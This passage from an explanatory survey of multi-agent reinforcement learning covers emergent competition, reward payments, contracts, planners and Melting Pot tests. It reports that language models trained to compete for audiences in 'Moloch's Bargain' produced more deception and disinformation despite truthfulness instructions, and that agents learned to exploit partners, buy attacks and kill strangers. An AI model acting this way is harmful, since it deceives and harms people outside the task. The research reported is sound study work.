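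| Version | Reward per step alive | Other rewards | Episode ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low competition | 1 | none | both agents are dead |
| Medium competition | 1 | −1 per step for a dead agent | one agent is left |
| High competition | 1 | −1 per step for a dead agent, 100 for a kill, −100 for dying | one agent is left |

The low-competition version had the most kills. Its agents didn't look for each other, but they almost always attacked an opponent that came within range. They neither gained nor lost anything by attacking. In the medium version, the agents learned to stop attacking opponents in range, and kills almost disappeared.

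The ending rule probably explains the difference. When the episode stops as soon as one agent is left, an agent that kills its rival also stops receiving its one point per step. A living opponent therefore has value, even though the agents do nothing for each other. The bonus of 100 for a kill exceeds this loss only if the episode would otherwise have fewer than 100 steps left. Fanti gives a similar reason why combat is rare in the high-competition version.

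This is weak evidence, because each version trained for only 10 million steps and the results were noisy. The restraint also didn't carry over to teams. When Fanti put four agents into two teams under the medium rules, they still attacked almost any opponent within range.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, studied a team contest with no weapons. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated physical world with walls, boxes and ramps, and they can grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, every hider earns 1 point if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of the episode, and nobody scores then. Agents earn nothing for touching objects.

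| New strategy | Team | Episodes of training before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a fort from boxes and locking it | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to climb into the fort | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding it to the fort | Seekers | About 380 million |
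| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy. Agents could ride boxes only because they could push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground.

The contest also led teammates to cooperate. Hiders often brought separate boxes to the building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Because teammates shared a reward, each benefited from the others' work.

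Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call a sequence like this an autocurriculum, meaning that the agents' own interactions generate their next tasks. As a contrast, they describe a person placing stones alone on a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. Once the person finds the best solution, which is to line the edge, there is nothing more to learn. With an opponent, when one side finds a good strategy, the other has to find an answer, which makes the old strategy fail. The tasks get harder without a designer writing them, and the difficulty stays near what each side can manage. Leibo and colleagues expect this from cooperation as well as competition, because solving one social problem often creates another.

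Baker and colleagues compared rivalry with curiosity, which they created by rewarding agents for reaching situations they had seldom visited. The curious agents moved boxes most when the researchers measured novelty only by the boxes' positions, and much less when they measured it by everything the agents could observe. Rivalry directed agents to the useful objects without the researchers having to single them out.

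The skills transferred less well than one might expect from the strategies. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tasks. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of them, including placing boxes on marked sites, than both agents trained with curiosity and agents starting from scratch. They were worse than the curiosity-trained agents at counting hidden objects. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although they had built forts for millions of episodes.

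The new challenges came partly from variation in the rooms and objects. When Baker and colleagues reduced that variation between episodes, fewer strategies emerged. They also expect this world to produce no strategies beyond the six.

### Core War

Core War is a 1984 programming game in which players write short programs, called warriors, in a simple language called Redcode. A simulator loads the warriors into random places in a circular memory of 8,000 cells and runs one instruction from each in turn. The memory holds code and data together, so a warrior can overwrite any cell, including its rival's instructions. A process stops if it runs a DAT instruction, so warriors attack by writing DATs where a rival will run them. A warrior can start many processes, and it survives as long as one is running.

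Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used language models to evolve warriors. In a battle of N warriors that lasts 𝒯 steps, the living ones share N/𝒯 points at each step:

fitness of warrior i = Σ (N/𝒯) × Aᵢ / (A₁ + … + A_N), summed over all steps,

where Aᵢ is 1 while warrior i is alive and 0 afterwards. Two warriors that both survive get 1 point each. If one crashes the other a quarter of the way through, the winner gets 1.75 and the loser 0.25. The total is always N as long as any warrior is alive, so warriors can't earn more between them by leaving each other alone. The whole gain from an attack is competition removed, and a living rival is worth nothing. No rate of scarcity or cost of injury could make cooperation pay under this formula, because the warriors have nothing to produce together.

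### Evolving against a growing set of rivals

The "Red Queen" hypothesis in biology holds that organisms have to keep adapting just to survive, because the organisms around them adapt too. Kumar and colleagues apply this idea to evolving Core War programs, called warriors. They begin with one warrior. In each round, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and edits programs, and the simulator scores them in battles against all the earlier champions together. The best program becomes the next champion and is not changed afterwards.

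Within a round, the search sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each kind. A weak but unusual warrior can therefore survive to become the ancestor of a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the single best warrior instead, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

Kumar and colleagues first tested evolution against one fixed opponent at a time, using 294 warriors written by people. A program that the language model wrote in a single attempt beat 1.7% of them on average. After they evolved a separate specialist against each human warrior, 96.3% of the human warriors lost to or tied with at least one specialist. But each specialist had learned to beat one rival, like the Pong agent that trained against the built-in opponent, and the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors.

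Kumar and colleagues then ran the full method from 96 starting warriors and tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human warriors that the search hadn't used as opponents. The share they beat or tied rose over the rounds, whether each new warrior faced only the latest champion or a longer history of champions. One of the best evolved warriors beat 80.1% and tied another 4.4%. The averages are plotted as fitted curves, which show the upward trend more clearly than its size.

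Over the rounds, champions from different runs behaved more alike, but their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human warriors, and its code by a numerical summary of the program's text. They compare the result to eyes, which evolved separately in mammals and insects. The convergence in behaviour was weak and visible only across many runs, and the fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

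The strongest warriors typically started many processes, which a rival had to stop one by one. This made them hard to kill, which was a good general strategy in a game that rewards only survival and destruction.

Rivalry can also produce cycles without progress, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles fell by 77% when new warriors faced up to ten earlier champions instead of one. *DEI* (2026) extends the method to several different language models that exchange champions, so each search faces opponents that another model wrote.

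The experiment shows that a changing set of rivals produces more general warriors than a single fixed one does, but not that the rivals have to evolve. Kumar and colleagues didn't test training against a varied set of human warriors from the start, which might have worked as well.

In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had language models revise their own competing programs between rounds of six games, including Core War. The models often failed to use the information they got from losing. After losing a round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next less than a third of the time, compared with 71% of rounds overall. Some of this gap would exist even if it learned well, because it lost more often to stronger opponents. But according to an analysis of their work, most of the models also made changes that weren't supported by the match logs or their own tests in more than 65% of rounds.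 More rivals made it harder for one program to stay ahead in Core War, where the lead changed hands in 48.4% of rounds with six players and 18.2% with two. Models stronger than these, which date from 2025, may learn more from their defeats.

### Where harder tasks can come from

Recent evidence from language models supports the case for rivalry. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models through self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, on two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The reasoning skills transferred beyond the games across different model architectures. Yang and colleagues add that an ordinary software test gives no further feedback once a program passes it, whereas an improving opponent continues to provide it.

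Other studies suggest such gains are limited. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained by self-play remained limited by the abilities of the model they started from. According to *Stratagem* (2026), ordinary self-play teaches tricks specific to the game. The same study obtained strong transfer to mathematics and programming by reinforcing only the games in which a model reasoned generally and adaptively.

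More training on competitive games can even reverse the gains. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on games with hidden roles, such as Werewolves, where villagers vote to expel disguised enemies. Training beyond 180 steps raised their win rate in the training games from 81.1% to 85.6%, but lowered it in games they hadn't trained on from 54.4% to 44.7%. Their speech in the training games also became more formulaic, and they came to prefer accusations that couldn't be disproved from the game's record over factual claims that could.

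Competition between agents can harm people outside it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this even though they were instructed to stay truthful. They could not attack each other, so a designer who checked only for harm between agents would have found none.

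A designer can also get harder tasks from the environment or from the judge. POET, an algorithm that Fanti describes, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that have to solve them. It often produces courses that agents can't solve when they train on those courses alone, so the sequence of easier ones matters. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the judges are programs that evolve alongside the agents they score, and the scoring can change only between stages of the search. Coding agents that evolved this way did better than a baseline system on both coding benchmarks. The objective kept changing even though no agent had a rival to destroy. The method can also include an adversarial element.

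Shared problems can also supply variety. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), agents trained to cooperate on a wide range of generated tasks. They became better at working with partners they hadn't met, without having trained with a population of different partners. However, they didn't make the tasks harder for each other, as hiders and seekers did.

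A shared problem may not lead to cooperation, because agents may solve it alone. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirmed an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. Its task generator therefore uses a solver to check what kind of cooperation each layout requires. A designer can then train agents on some layouts and test them on others that require the same kind.

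Agents can also compete without eliminating each other. In hide-and-seek, a hider loses points when a seeker spots it but keeps playing, and in Pong, a player that misses gets another ball, yet both games taught agents skills they wouldn't have needed alone. Evolved predators put similar pressure on their prey, but the losers die. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues ran the same world with and without the power to eliminate rivals, so their results are better evidence for learning from opponents than for letting opponents destroy one another. To test whether elimination adds anything, a designer could return crashed Core War warriors to memory after a delay, deduct points for each crash, and compare how the resulting champions and those from the standard game perform against unfamiliar programs.

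## Payments and contracts that make cooperation worth more

When agents can produce something together, a designer can let them transfer rewards to each other so that cooperating earns more than harming others, without removing any harmful action. Payments between warriors in Core War could not make it worthwhile to keep a rival alive, because the warriors have nothing to produce together.

Researchers often test such designs in Cleanup, the game for which Gallego's coding agent improved programs. Agents earn one point per apple. Apples grow in an orchard, at a rate that falls linearly as waste builds up in a nearby river, and stop growing when the waste reaches a threshold. Each episode starts with waste above the threshold and no apples. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but only at the river, where there are no apples.

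Suppose two agents each get 10 apples per hundred steps when both clean the river a little and then compete for apples. If one cleans all the time, the other collects 40 and the cleaner gets nothing, so a selfish agent won't keep cleaning. If the harvester pays the cleaner more than 10 but fewer than 30 apples, both end up with more than 10. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that payment can make otherwise unrewarded work worthwhile and that many different payments would work.

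### Agents that learn to pay each other

The obvious design gives agents an extra action that sends reward to another agent. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains why standard reinforcement learning handles this badly. Each agent credits an action with the reward that follows in the same episode, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually over several episodes, so the payer learns from the reward it gave away but not from the benefit.

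Yang and colleagues instead gave each agent a separate network that sets payments, and trained it by anticipating the recipient's learning. Let θ be the numbers that define the recipient's policy, and η the numbers that define the payer's payments.

1. The agents play an episode. At each step the recipient gets its reward from the game plus the payment that η assigns to its action.
2. The recipient learns as usual, with learning rate β:
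 θ′ = θ + β × (slope of its total reward, payments included, as θ changes).
3. The agents play another episode, in which the recipient uses θ′. The payer scores its payments by
 J = (payer's game reward in the new episode) − α × (payments it made in the first episode),
 where α sets how much payments count as a cost.
4. The payer adjusts η in the direction that raises J. Payments affect its game reward only through θ′, so the slope of J is
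 (change in θ′ per change in η) × (change in the payer's game reward per change in θ′) − α × (change in payments per change in η).

Foerster and colleagues' agents also anticipated a partner's learning, but they influenced it only through their own moves. Here the payer can also influence the partner's learning through payments, and it measures their effect after the partner has actually updated.

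In the game Escape Room, one of two agents must pull a lever, losing a point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Going to the door while nobody holds the lever also loses a point. Suppose one agent, the payer, always goes to the door and pays the other, the recipient, w points for pulling the lever, which the recipient does with probability p. The recipient averages p(w − 1), so one learning step with learning rate β changes p by β(w − 1). The payer's game reward averages 11p − 1, so each extra point of payment raises its next average game reward by 11β and its costs by αp, where α is the payer's cost per point paid.

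With α = 1, p = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the gain is 1.1 and the cost 0.2, so the payer raises its offer. If the recipient learns ten times more slowly, the gain is only 0.11, and the payer cuts its offer before the recipient has learned to pull the lever. Yang and colleagues list this as an open problem with their method.

In the experiments, pairs of paying agents came close to the best possible combined reward of 9. Groups of three, in which two agents had to pull the lever, came close to 8. Ordinary learners either stayed at the start or rushed to the door, and ended with rewards below zero. Learners with a give-reward action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely across 20 runs.

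On two small Cleanup maps, pairs of agents that could pay each other earned nearly as much reward as a centralised learner trained on their combined reward. One agent cleaned, while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

The payments became less accurate during training. Yang and colleagues periodically tested a harvester with scripted partners, and for much of training it paid far more for clearing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it also paid for misses, probably because its real partner no longer missed and it had lost the ability to tell hits from misses. These results come from five runs of a two-agent game without a weapon.

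### Buying the wrong behaviour

An agent can also use payments to exploit a partner. Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −3. The ordinary learner came to cooperate while the payer came to defect. Cooperating always gives a player one point less than defecting, so a payment slightly above 1 is enough to induce it. The recipient then does barely better than under mutual defection, and the combined game reward is about −3, worse than the total of −2 under mutual cooperation.

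Agents could also use payments to buy attacks. Suppose three agents share a field that grows ten apples every hundred steps, and removing one agent for that time raises the others' harvest from 3.3 to 5 apples each. If aiming takes as long as picking two apples, an agent that shoots loses a third of an apple overall, so it has no reason to attack. But the bystander would gain 1.7 apples, so it can pay the shooter half an apple and both will gain. In large groups, most of the benefit of removing an agent goes to bystanders, which normally weakens the motive to attack. Payments can restore that motive.

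Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from misusing payments, which recipients can't refuse. Paying doesn't reduce the payer's apples. The cost affects only the update of the payment network, so a designer who wants true transfers would have to deduct payments from the payer's reward.

### When the size of rewards changes

A payment that was large enough can become too small if rewards grow. Suppose an agent has learned to pay its partner 1.2 for an act that loses the partner 1 point. If every reward doubles, the partner loses 2 points and the payment no longer covers the loss, although the dilemma is the same. Rewards can change size when designers replace simulated signals with real sensors, or when demand for a product shifts.

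In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) rescaled rewards during training in four settings: a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two agents and with four, and a version of Harvest with twelve. The rewards rose steadily, decayed towards zero, rose in steps or followed an irregular wave, with 20 runs per condition. Agents using Yang and colleagues' method kept cooperating despite these changes in the four-agent coin game but cooperated much less in the other settings.

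Fixed payments did badly too. In one such method, agents exchange tokens worth x, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires x to be at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With Yang and colleagues' payoffs, x must be at least 1, or at least 10 if all rewards grow tenfold. In some tests, agents with fixed tokens cooperated less than agents with no incentives.

Altmann and colleagues instead base payments on differences in reward. An agent that did at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours its latest reward. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that number, and the reply is added to the first agent's reward and subtracted from the neighbour's. Suppose an attacker gets 4 and its victim has been averaging 0. The victim replies −4, so the attacker ends with 0 and the victim with 4. With rewards swapped this way, cooperating earns more whatever the partner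 does, because R exceeds S and T exceeds P. This still holds if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten.

This method kept agents cooperating through the first three kinds of change. Under the irregular wave, cooperation dipped when rewards came close to zero and then recovered. But the method responds to any lasting difference in reward, whatever caused it, so an agent that earns more through skill would also lose reward to a poorer neighbour. It also relies on truthful reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could lead to unjustified penalties. If no agent takes part, the system reverts to ordinary learning.

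### Contracts

Agents whose promises are unreliable can make them binding before they act. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a signing stage to the game. One agent proposes a contract, a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on how they behave, and the others accept or reject it. If they accept, the environment carries out the transfers.

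In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the target gets 0. A contract could make an attacker pay its target a fine of 1.5. If both attack, the fines cancel out.

| With a fine of 1.5 | Partner leaves it alone | Partner attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave partner alone | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Attack | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

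Attacking a peaceful partner now earns 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from leaving it alone. Against an attacker, restraint earns 1.5 and attacking earns 1. In general, the fine has to exceed both greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). Both equal 1 here. If all payoffs tripled, both would equal 3, and a fine of 1.5 would be too small.

A fine too small to deter attacks doesn't lower the players' total payoff in this game, because it only transfers points between them. With a fine of 0.5, both players attack and get 1 each, as they would without a contract. In Hawk-Dove, by contrast, increasing the points lost to injury lowers everyone's payoff until the loss is large enough to deter attacks.

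Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell prove that with such contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest total reward the game allows. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each agent's plan remains its best choice at every later stage, so that none depends on an empty threat. The result needs several conditions:

- All agents can observe the full state of the game.
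- The available contracts are rich enough to attach the necessary transfers to behaviour in each situation.
- One agent makes the proposal, and the others can reject it.
- Nobody can break a contract once all have signed.

The proposer does best by making the total as large as possible and keeping everything above what the others would earn without a contract. In the example, each player gets 1 without a contract, so the proposer can add a clause under which its partner also gives it almost 2 points. The partner then ends up with just over 1 and the proposer with almost 5. The total is still 6 and the fighting ends, but the gains are not divided fairly.

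An agent that can threaten its partner has an advantage in negotiating a contract. Suppose the proposer has a stronger weapon, which lowers its partner's payoff from mutual attack to 0.5. The partner now accepts anything above 0.5, so the proposer can take almost 5.5. A designer who relies on contracts should therefore still limit the strength of weapons, because it affects the terms even if nobody attacks.

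The guarantee also fails when two agents can make proposals. *CoopEval* cites a related result from economics that payments don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player can commit to them without the other's agreement.

The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues, 2024), tested the method in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution control and a shared resource.

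*CoopEval* compared contracts with other mechanisms in four social dilemmas played by six language models. Each model proposed a contract, and the players voted to choose one. Scores run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates fully.

| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' full histories | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 0.32 |
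| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Scores under contracts varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, scored 1.14, and GPT-4o scored 0.45. A score above 1 means that a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, at its partners' expense. When the researchers simulated a population in which better-scoring models spread, the average under contracts rose to almost 1. The theoretical result in *CoopEval* is weaker than the one-proposer result, because it shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium but not that it is the only one. Rejecting every contract and always defecting is also an equilibrium.

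### Who enforces the deal

A binding contract relies on something outside the game to collect the fines. If the agents have to punish defaulters themselves, each would rather leave the work to the others, because punishing brings no reward of its own. Baumann notes that enforcing social norms often creates this second free-rider problem.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares contracts enforced by code with contracts enforced by a judge. Two language-model agents, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Each starts with 14 chips of its own colour and two green chips for the neutral squares. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

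In one version, agents can promise to pay for squares the other enters later, and they can break those promises. Wyse and colleagues added three kinds of contract:

- The agents agree who pays for which squares, a judge model turns the agreement into code, and the code moves the chips. An agent that can't pay immediately scores zero.
- The agreement stays in ordinary language, and the judge reads the whole negotiation at each move to decide whether it applies.
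- The agents agree to transfer up to 20 points at the end if one of them reaches the goal, and code collects the payment.

Contracts that transfer points matter most where one agent needs help and the other doesn't. Suppose Red can reach the goal alone and finish with 70 points, while Blue needs one red chip. Providing the chip lowers Red's score to 65 and raises Blue's from 0 to 75. Red has no selfish reason to help unless Blue gives it more than 5 points in return. If Blue gives 15, Red finishes with 80 and Blue with 60.

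Without contracts, the models did poorly on such unequal boards. Contracts they negotiated themselves could produce better cooperative outcomes than ordinary trading. Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, but it was a neutral model that neither agent could bribe or replace. Each game paired two copies of the same model, so the results don't show how a weaker negotiator would fare against a stronger one.

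### Planners that set the payments

A designer can also let a planner choose the payments. The planner is an additional agent that rewards and punishes the others. With an unlimited budget, it could pay each agent the sum of the other agents' rewards, so that every agent gained from a higher total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this would take 6 extra points per round of mutual cooperation.

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained a planner to encourage cooperation with smaller payments. Like Yang and colleagues' payer, it works out how a payment would change each agent's next learning step and how that change would affect rewards. But it aims to raise the total game reward of all the agents, minus a small penalty for its own interventions. The table shows how often two agents both cooperated, averaged over ten runs, after 4,000 rounds without a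 planner, after 4,000 with one, and after 4,000 more with the planner switched off.

| Game | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the Stag Hunt, the agents began by cooperating 25% of the time, below the 50% at which cooperating becomes the better choice. The planner raised their rate above 50%, and they then had no reason to stop cooperating. Temporary payments can therefore be enough where the only obstacle is fear that others won't cooperate. Where agents can gain by exploiting a cooperator, the payments or the threat of fines must stay in place.

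The planner can stay on without making large payments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once cooperation was common, and the payments needed shrank towards zero. When agents cooperate 99% of the time, a planner that rewards cooperation has to pay in almost every round, while one that fines defection has to act in very few.

The planner did worse under tighter limits. When it could only redistribute rewards, mutual cooperation fell to 91% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and averaged 69% in the Stag Hunt, with very large differences between runs. When it had to estimate the effects of payments from sampled play, cooperation fell to 61% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52% in Chicken. The basic method also assumes the planner can see each agent's policy, but Baumann and colleagues point out agents may have reason to hide their policies. A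 planner can instead infer policies from actions.

A planner with the wrong aim, such as maximising the total harvest, could make matters worse. In Commons Harvest, the group's harvest recovered as agents shot one another more often, so such a planner might keep some of the shooting going. In Cleanup, it could leave one agent at the river all the time with nothing to eat, as some of Gallego's programs did.

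In *Position*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose a framework called Social Environment Design, in which the agents vote on the planner's aim. Each round, the agents report their preferences, a voting rule turns these into an objective, and the planner chooses rules to maximise it. The agents then act under those rules, and the next round continues from where the last ended. To restrict the planner's power, the framework limits how far the rules may depart from a starting set.

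In an apple-picking game based on Harvest, a planner taxes apples and redistributes the proceeds every 50 steps. Players vote on whether it should pursue productivity or equality. Suppose one tax policy gives three agents 10, 10 and 1 apples, and another gives them 6 each. A planner that maximises the total chooses the first policy, which yields 21 apples instead of 18. One that maximises the smallest share chooses the second, which gives the worst-off agent 6 apples instead of 1.

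Voting on the objective can still give the planner the wrong aim. Two of the three agents gain under the unequal policy, so a selfish majority would vote to maximize the total. The framework also lets the planner's own preferences, which may be entirely selfish, influence the choice of objective. Agents can misreport their preferences too, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a planner could make honest reporting worthwhile.

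## Melting Pot and whether cooperation survives new partners

Payments, contracts and shared prizes can make cooperation the better choice among agents that learn together. Most of the experiments so far tested agents with the partners they had trained with, or with copies of themselves. An agent that cooperates in such a test may have learned to cooperate in general, or only with familiar partners. Researchers can find out by pairing it with held-out partners, agents that took no part in its training.

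Melting Pot, a suite of test worlds from DeepMind, systematically tests how agents behave with partners they didn't train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will make up most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and other companies' cars. They have to drive well in both cases, alongside drivers they have never met.

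### How a test works

Melting Pot separates the physical rules of a world, called the substrate, from the agents in it. The substrate includes the map, the objects and what each action does. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population, which is a set of agents that the researchers trained in advance and kept for testing. The agents under test, called the focal population, may train in the substrate without limit, but they don't meet the background agents until the test and can't learn during it.

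Building a new test world takes about as much work as building a small computer game. But other agents are part of what an agent has to cope with, so changing the background population turns an old map into a new test. Leibo and colleagues made about 85 scenarios this way from 21 maps, or substrates. They shaped the background agents' behaviour by rewarding them for particular events, and sometimes combined several trained behaviours with a short script. In Cleanup, the river and orchard game, one such agent cleans only while others are cleaning.

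In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents, so the test shows whether a cooperative group keeps cooperating when a few strangers join it. In visitor mode, background agents are the majority, and the focal agents have to adapt to their habits. In a universalisation test, copies of a single focal agent fill every place, which exposes agents that depend on others to do a different job.

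The score counts only the focal agents' average total reward:

score = (focal average − worst average) / (best average − worst average).

The worst and best averages are the lowest and highest among all the agents the researchers tried in that scenario. The lowest usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the highest usually comes from an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly in the scenario. Suppose five focal agents collect 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10 apples, an average of 20. If random agents average 5 and exploiters 45, the score is (20 − 5) / (45 − 5) = 0.375.

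This scale can mislead. In the game Coins, taking a coin of the partner's colour earns one point and makes the partner lose two. Random agents do so badly that every trained agent got a high score. Yet Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, examined the trained agents' behaviour and found that none had learned to cooperate. Their version of the suite has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

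### Two visitors in the orchard

One scenario in the newer suite uses an open version of Commons Harvest, where no walls protect the apples. Apples regrow more slowly than in Perolat and colleagues' version. The chance that an apple regrows in a given step is 2.5% with at least three apples nearby, 0.5% with two and 0.1% with one, so the average waits are 40, 200 and 1,000 steps. An agent that cuts the number of neighbouring apples from three to one makes the next apple take 25 times as long to regrow, on average.

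Five focal agents share this orchard with two visitors. The visitors trained alongside agents rewarded for hitting others. They received no such reward themselves, but they became quick to fire and good at dodging, and they harvest without restraint. To do well, the focal agents have to leave enough apples in each patch and drive off the visitors by firing when one comes close. Focal agents that have learned restraint but not defence leave apples for the visitors to eat.

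A companion scenario has two visitors that strip patches but never fire, because their training penalized firing. Agapiou and colleagues expect residents to keep these visitors away more easily. A designer could compare a group's harvests in the two scenarios to estimate how much of its loss comes from the visitors' ability to fight.

Exploiters are a poor upper limit here. In the 2021 tests, they did badly in the open orchard and in Cleanup because each pursued its own reward when the group needed to cooperate.

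### Agents trained for group reward

Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms for a billion steps per agent. Each algorithm had a selfish version, which learned from its own reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the average reward of all the players. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones when playing with strangers.

The difference was clear in two worlds where agents collect tokens and then meet in pairs to play a matrix game. An agent's tokens determine how it plays, so one carrying three cooperate tokens and one defect token plays as if it cooperated 75% of the time. With the Stag Hunt payoffs given earlier, it would earn 0.25 against a partner carrying only defect tokens, and the partner would earn 2.5. The player with the lower payoff then leaves the game for 200 steps, a fifth of the episode.

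With two of the three algorithms, prosocial agents earned about as much as selfish ones during training but scored closer to random in the tests. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had trained only with one another and so had learned only cooperative strategies, which defectors could exploit.

Cleanup was an exception, because only prosocial agents did significantly better than random there. But even with familiar partners, group reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped, and the agent may learn to do nothing while others work.

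Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison with three training runs per substrate instead of one. Selfish agents again did better overall, but prosocial agents did best in Cleanup, in the open orchard and in the token worlds based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt result reverses the one from 2021, but the newer tests also used different learners and scenarios, so the cause is unclear. The evidence that neither kind of reward works best everywhere is stronger than the evidence for a ranking in any one world.

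The score also doesn't include the background agents' rewards. In visitor mode, background agents usually earned more when the focal agents were prosocial. In a token world based on the game of Chicken, prosocial focal agents greatly raised the background agents' average reward but made rewards slightly less equal among them, probably because only some found a prosocial partner to exploit. An agent with a low focal score can therefore be one that gives up some of its own reward to benefit others.

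### A contest that rewarded killing the stranger

In 2023, more than 600 people took part in a public contest on four Melting Pot substrates. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 8 of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline on 51 held-out scenarios. Teams could adjust their agents after seeing their scores on 12 of these scenarios, so the test was not entirely blind.

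The winning team wrote rules by hand for each world instead of training its agents. In one world, Territory: Rooms, players are rewarded for claiming walls with a beam. The winning agents opened with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. If a neighbour didn't do the same, they treated it as a stranger, took its walls, and hunted it if they could reach it. In a video of one contest entry, two focal agents first killed the only background agent and then shared the territory peacefully.

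Another leading team used a similar signal and attributed its agents' aggression to the rules. A killed player never returns, so its territory stays free for the rest of the episode. The score also didn't count any of the victim's losses. Like Turchin and Burtsev's ravens, the agents used a marker to decide whom to spare, but here programmers invented the marker.

Some agents exploited strangers without attacking them. In a Cleanup scenario where the background agents clean if a focal agent does, focal agents lined up to recognise one another, got the background agents to start cleaning, and then spent their time eating apples.

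Among the top 12 entries, teams with high focal scores often left the background agents badly off, and hand-written agents did so most. Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the contest ranked teams only on how well their agents achieved their own goals. They recommend scoring the effect on background agents too. They would also rank teams separately in each world, because the top two teams excelled in a few worlds and did very badly in others.

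### Faster worlds and language-model agents

Training agents in Melting Pot takes a lot of computing. *SocialJax* rebuilds nine of its worlds to run on graphics processors. A billion steps of Coins take under three hours on one of them, compared with about 150 hours for Melting Pot with a common training library on the same machine. Cleanup runs 50 to 140 times faster. Faster training makes it practical to repeat an experiment under many different rules.

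One such experiment varied how much agents share their rewards. With a sharing ratio of 0.5, an agent values a co-player's point half as much as its own, so in a two-player game it keeps two thirds of each reward and gives away one third. The table shows the average return after training.

| World | Ratio 0 (own reward only) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (fully shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
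| Commons Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
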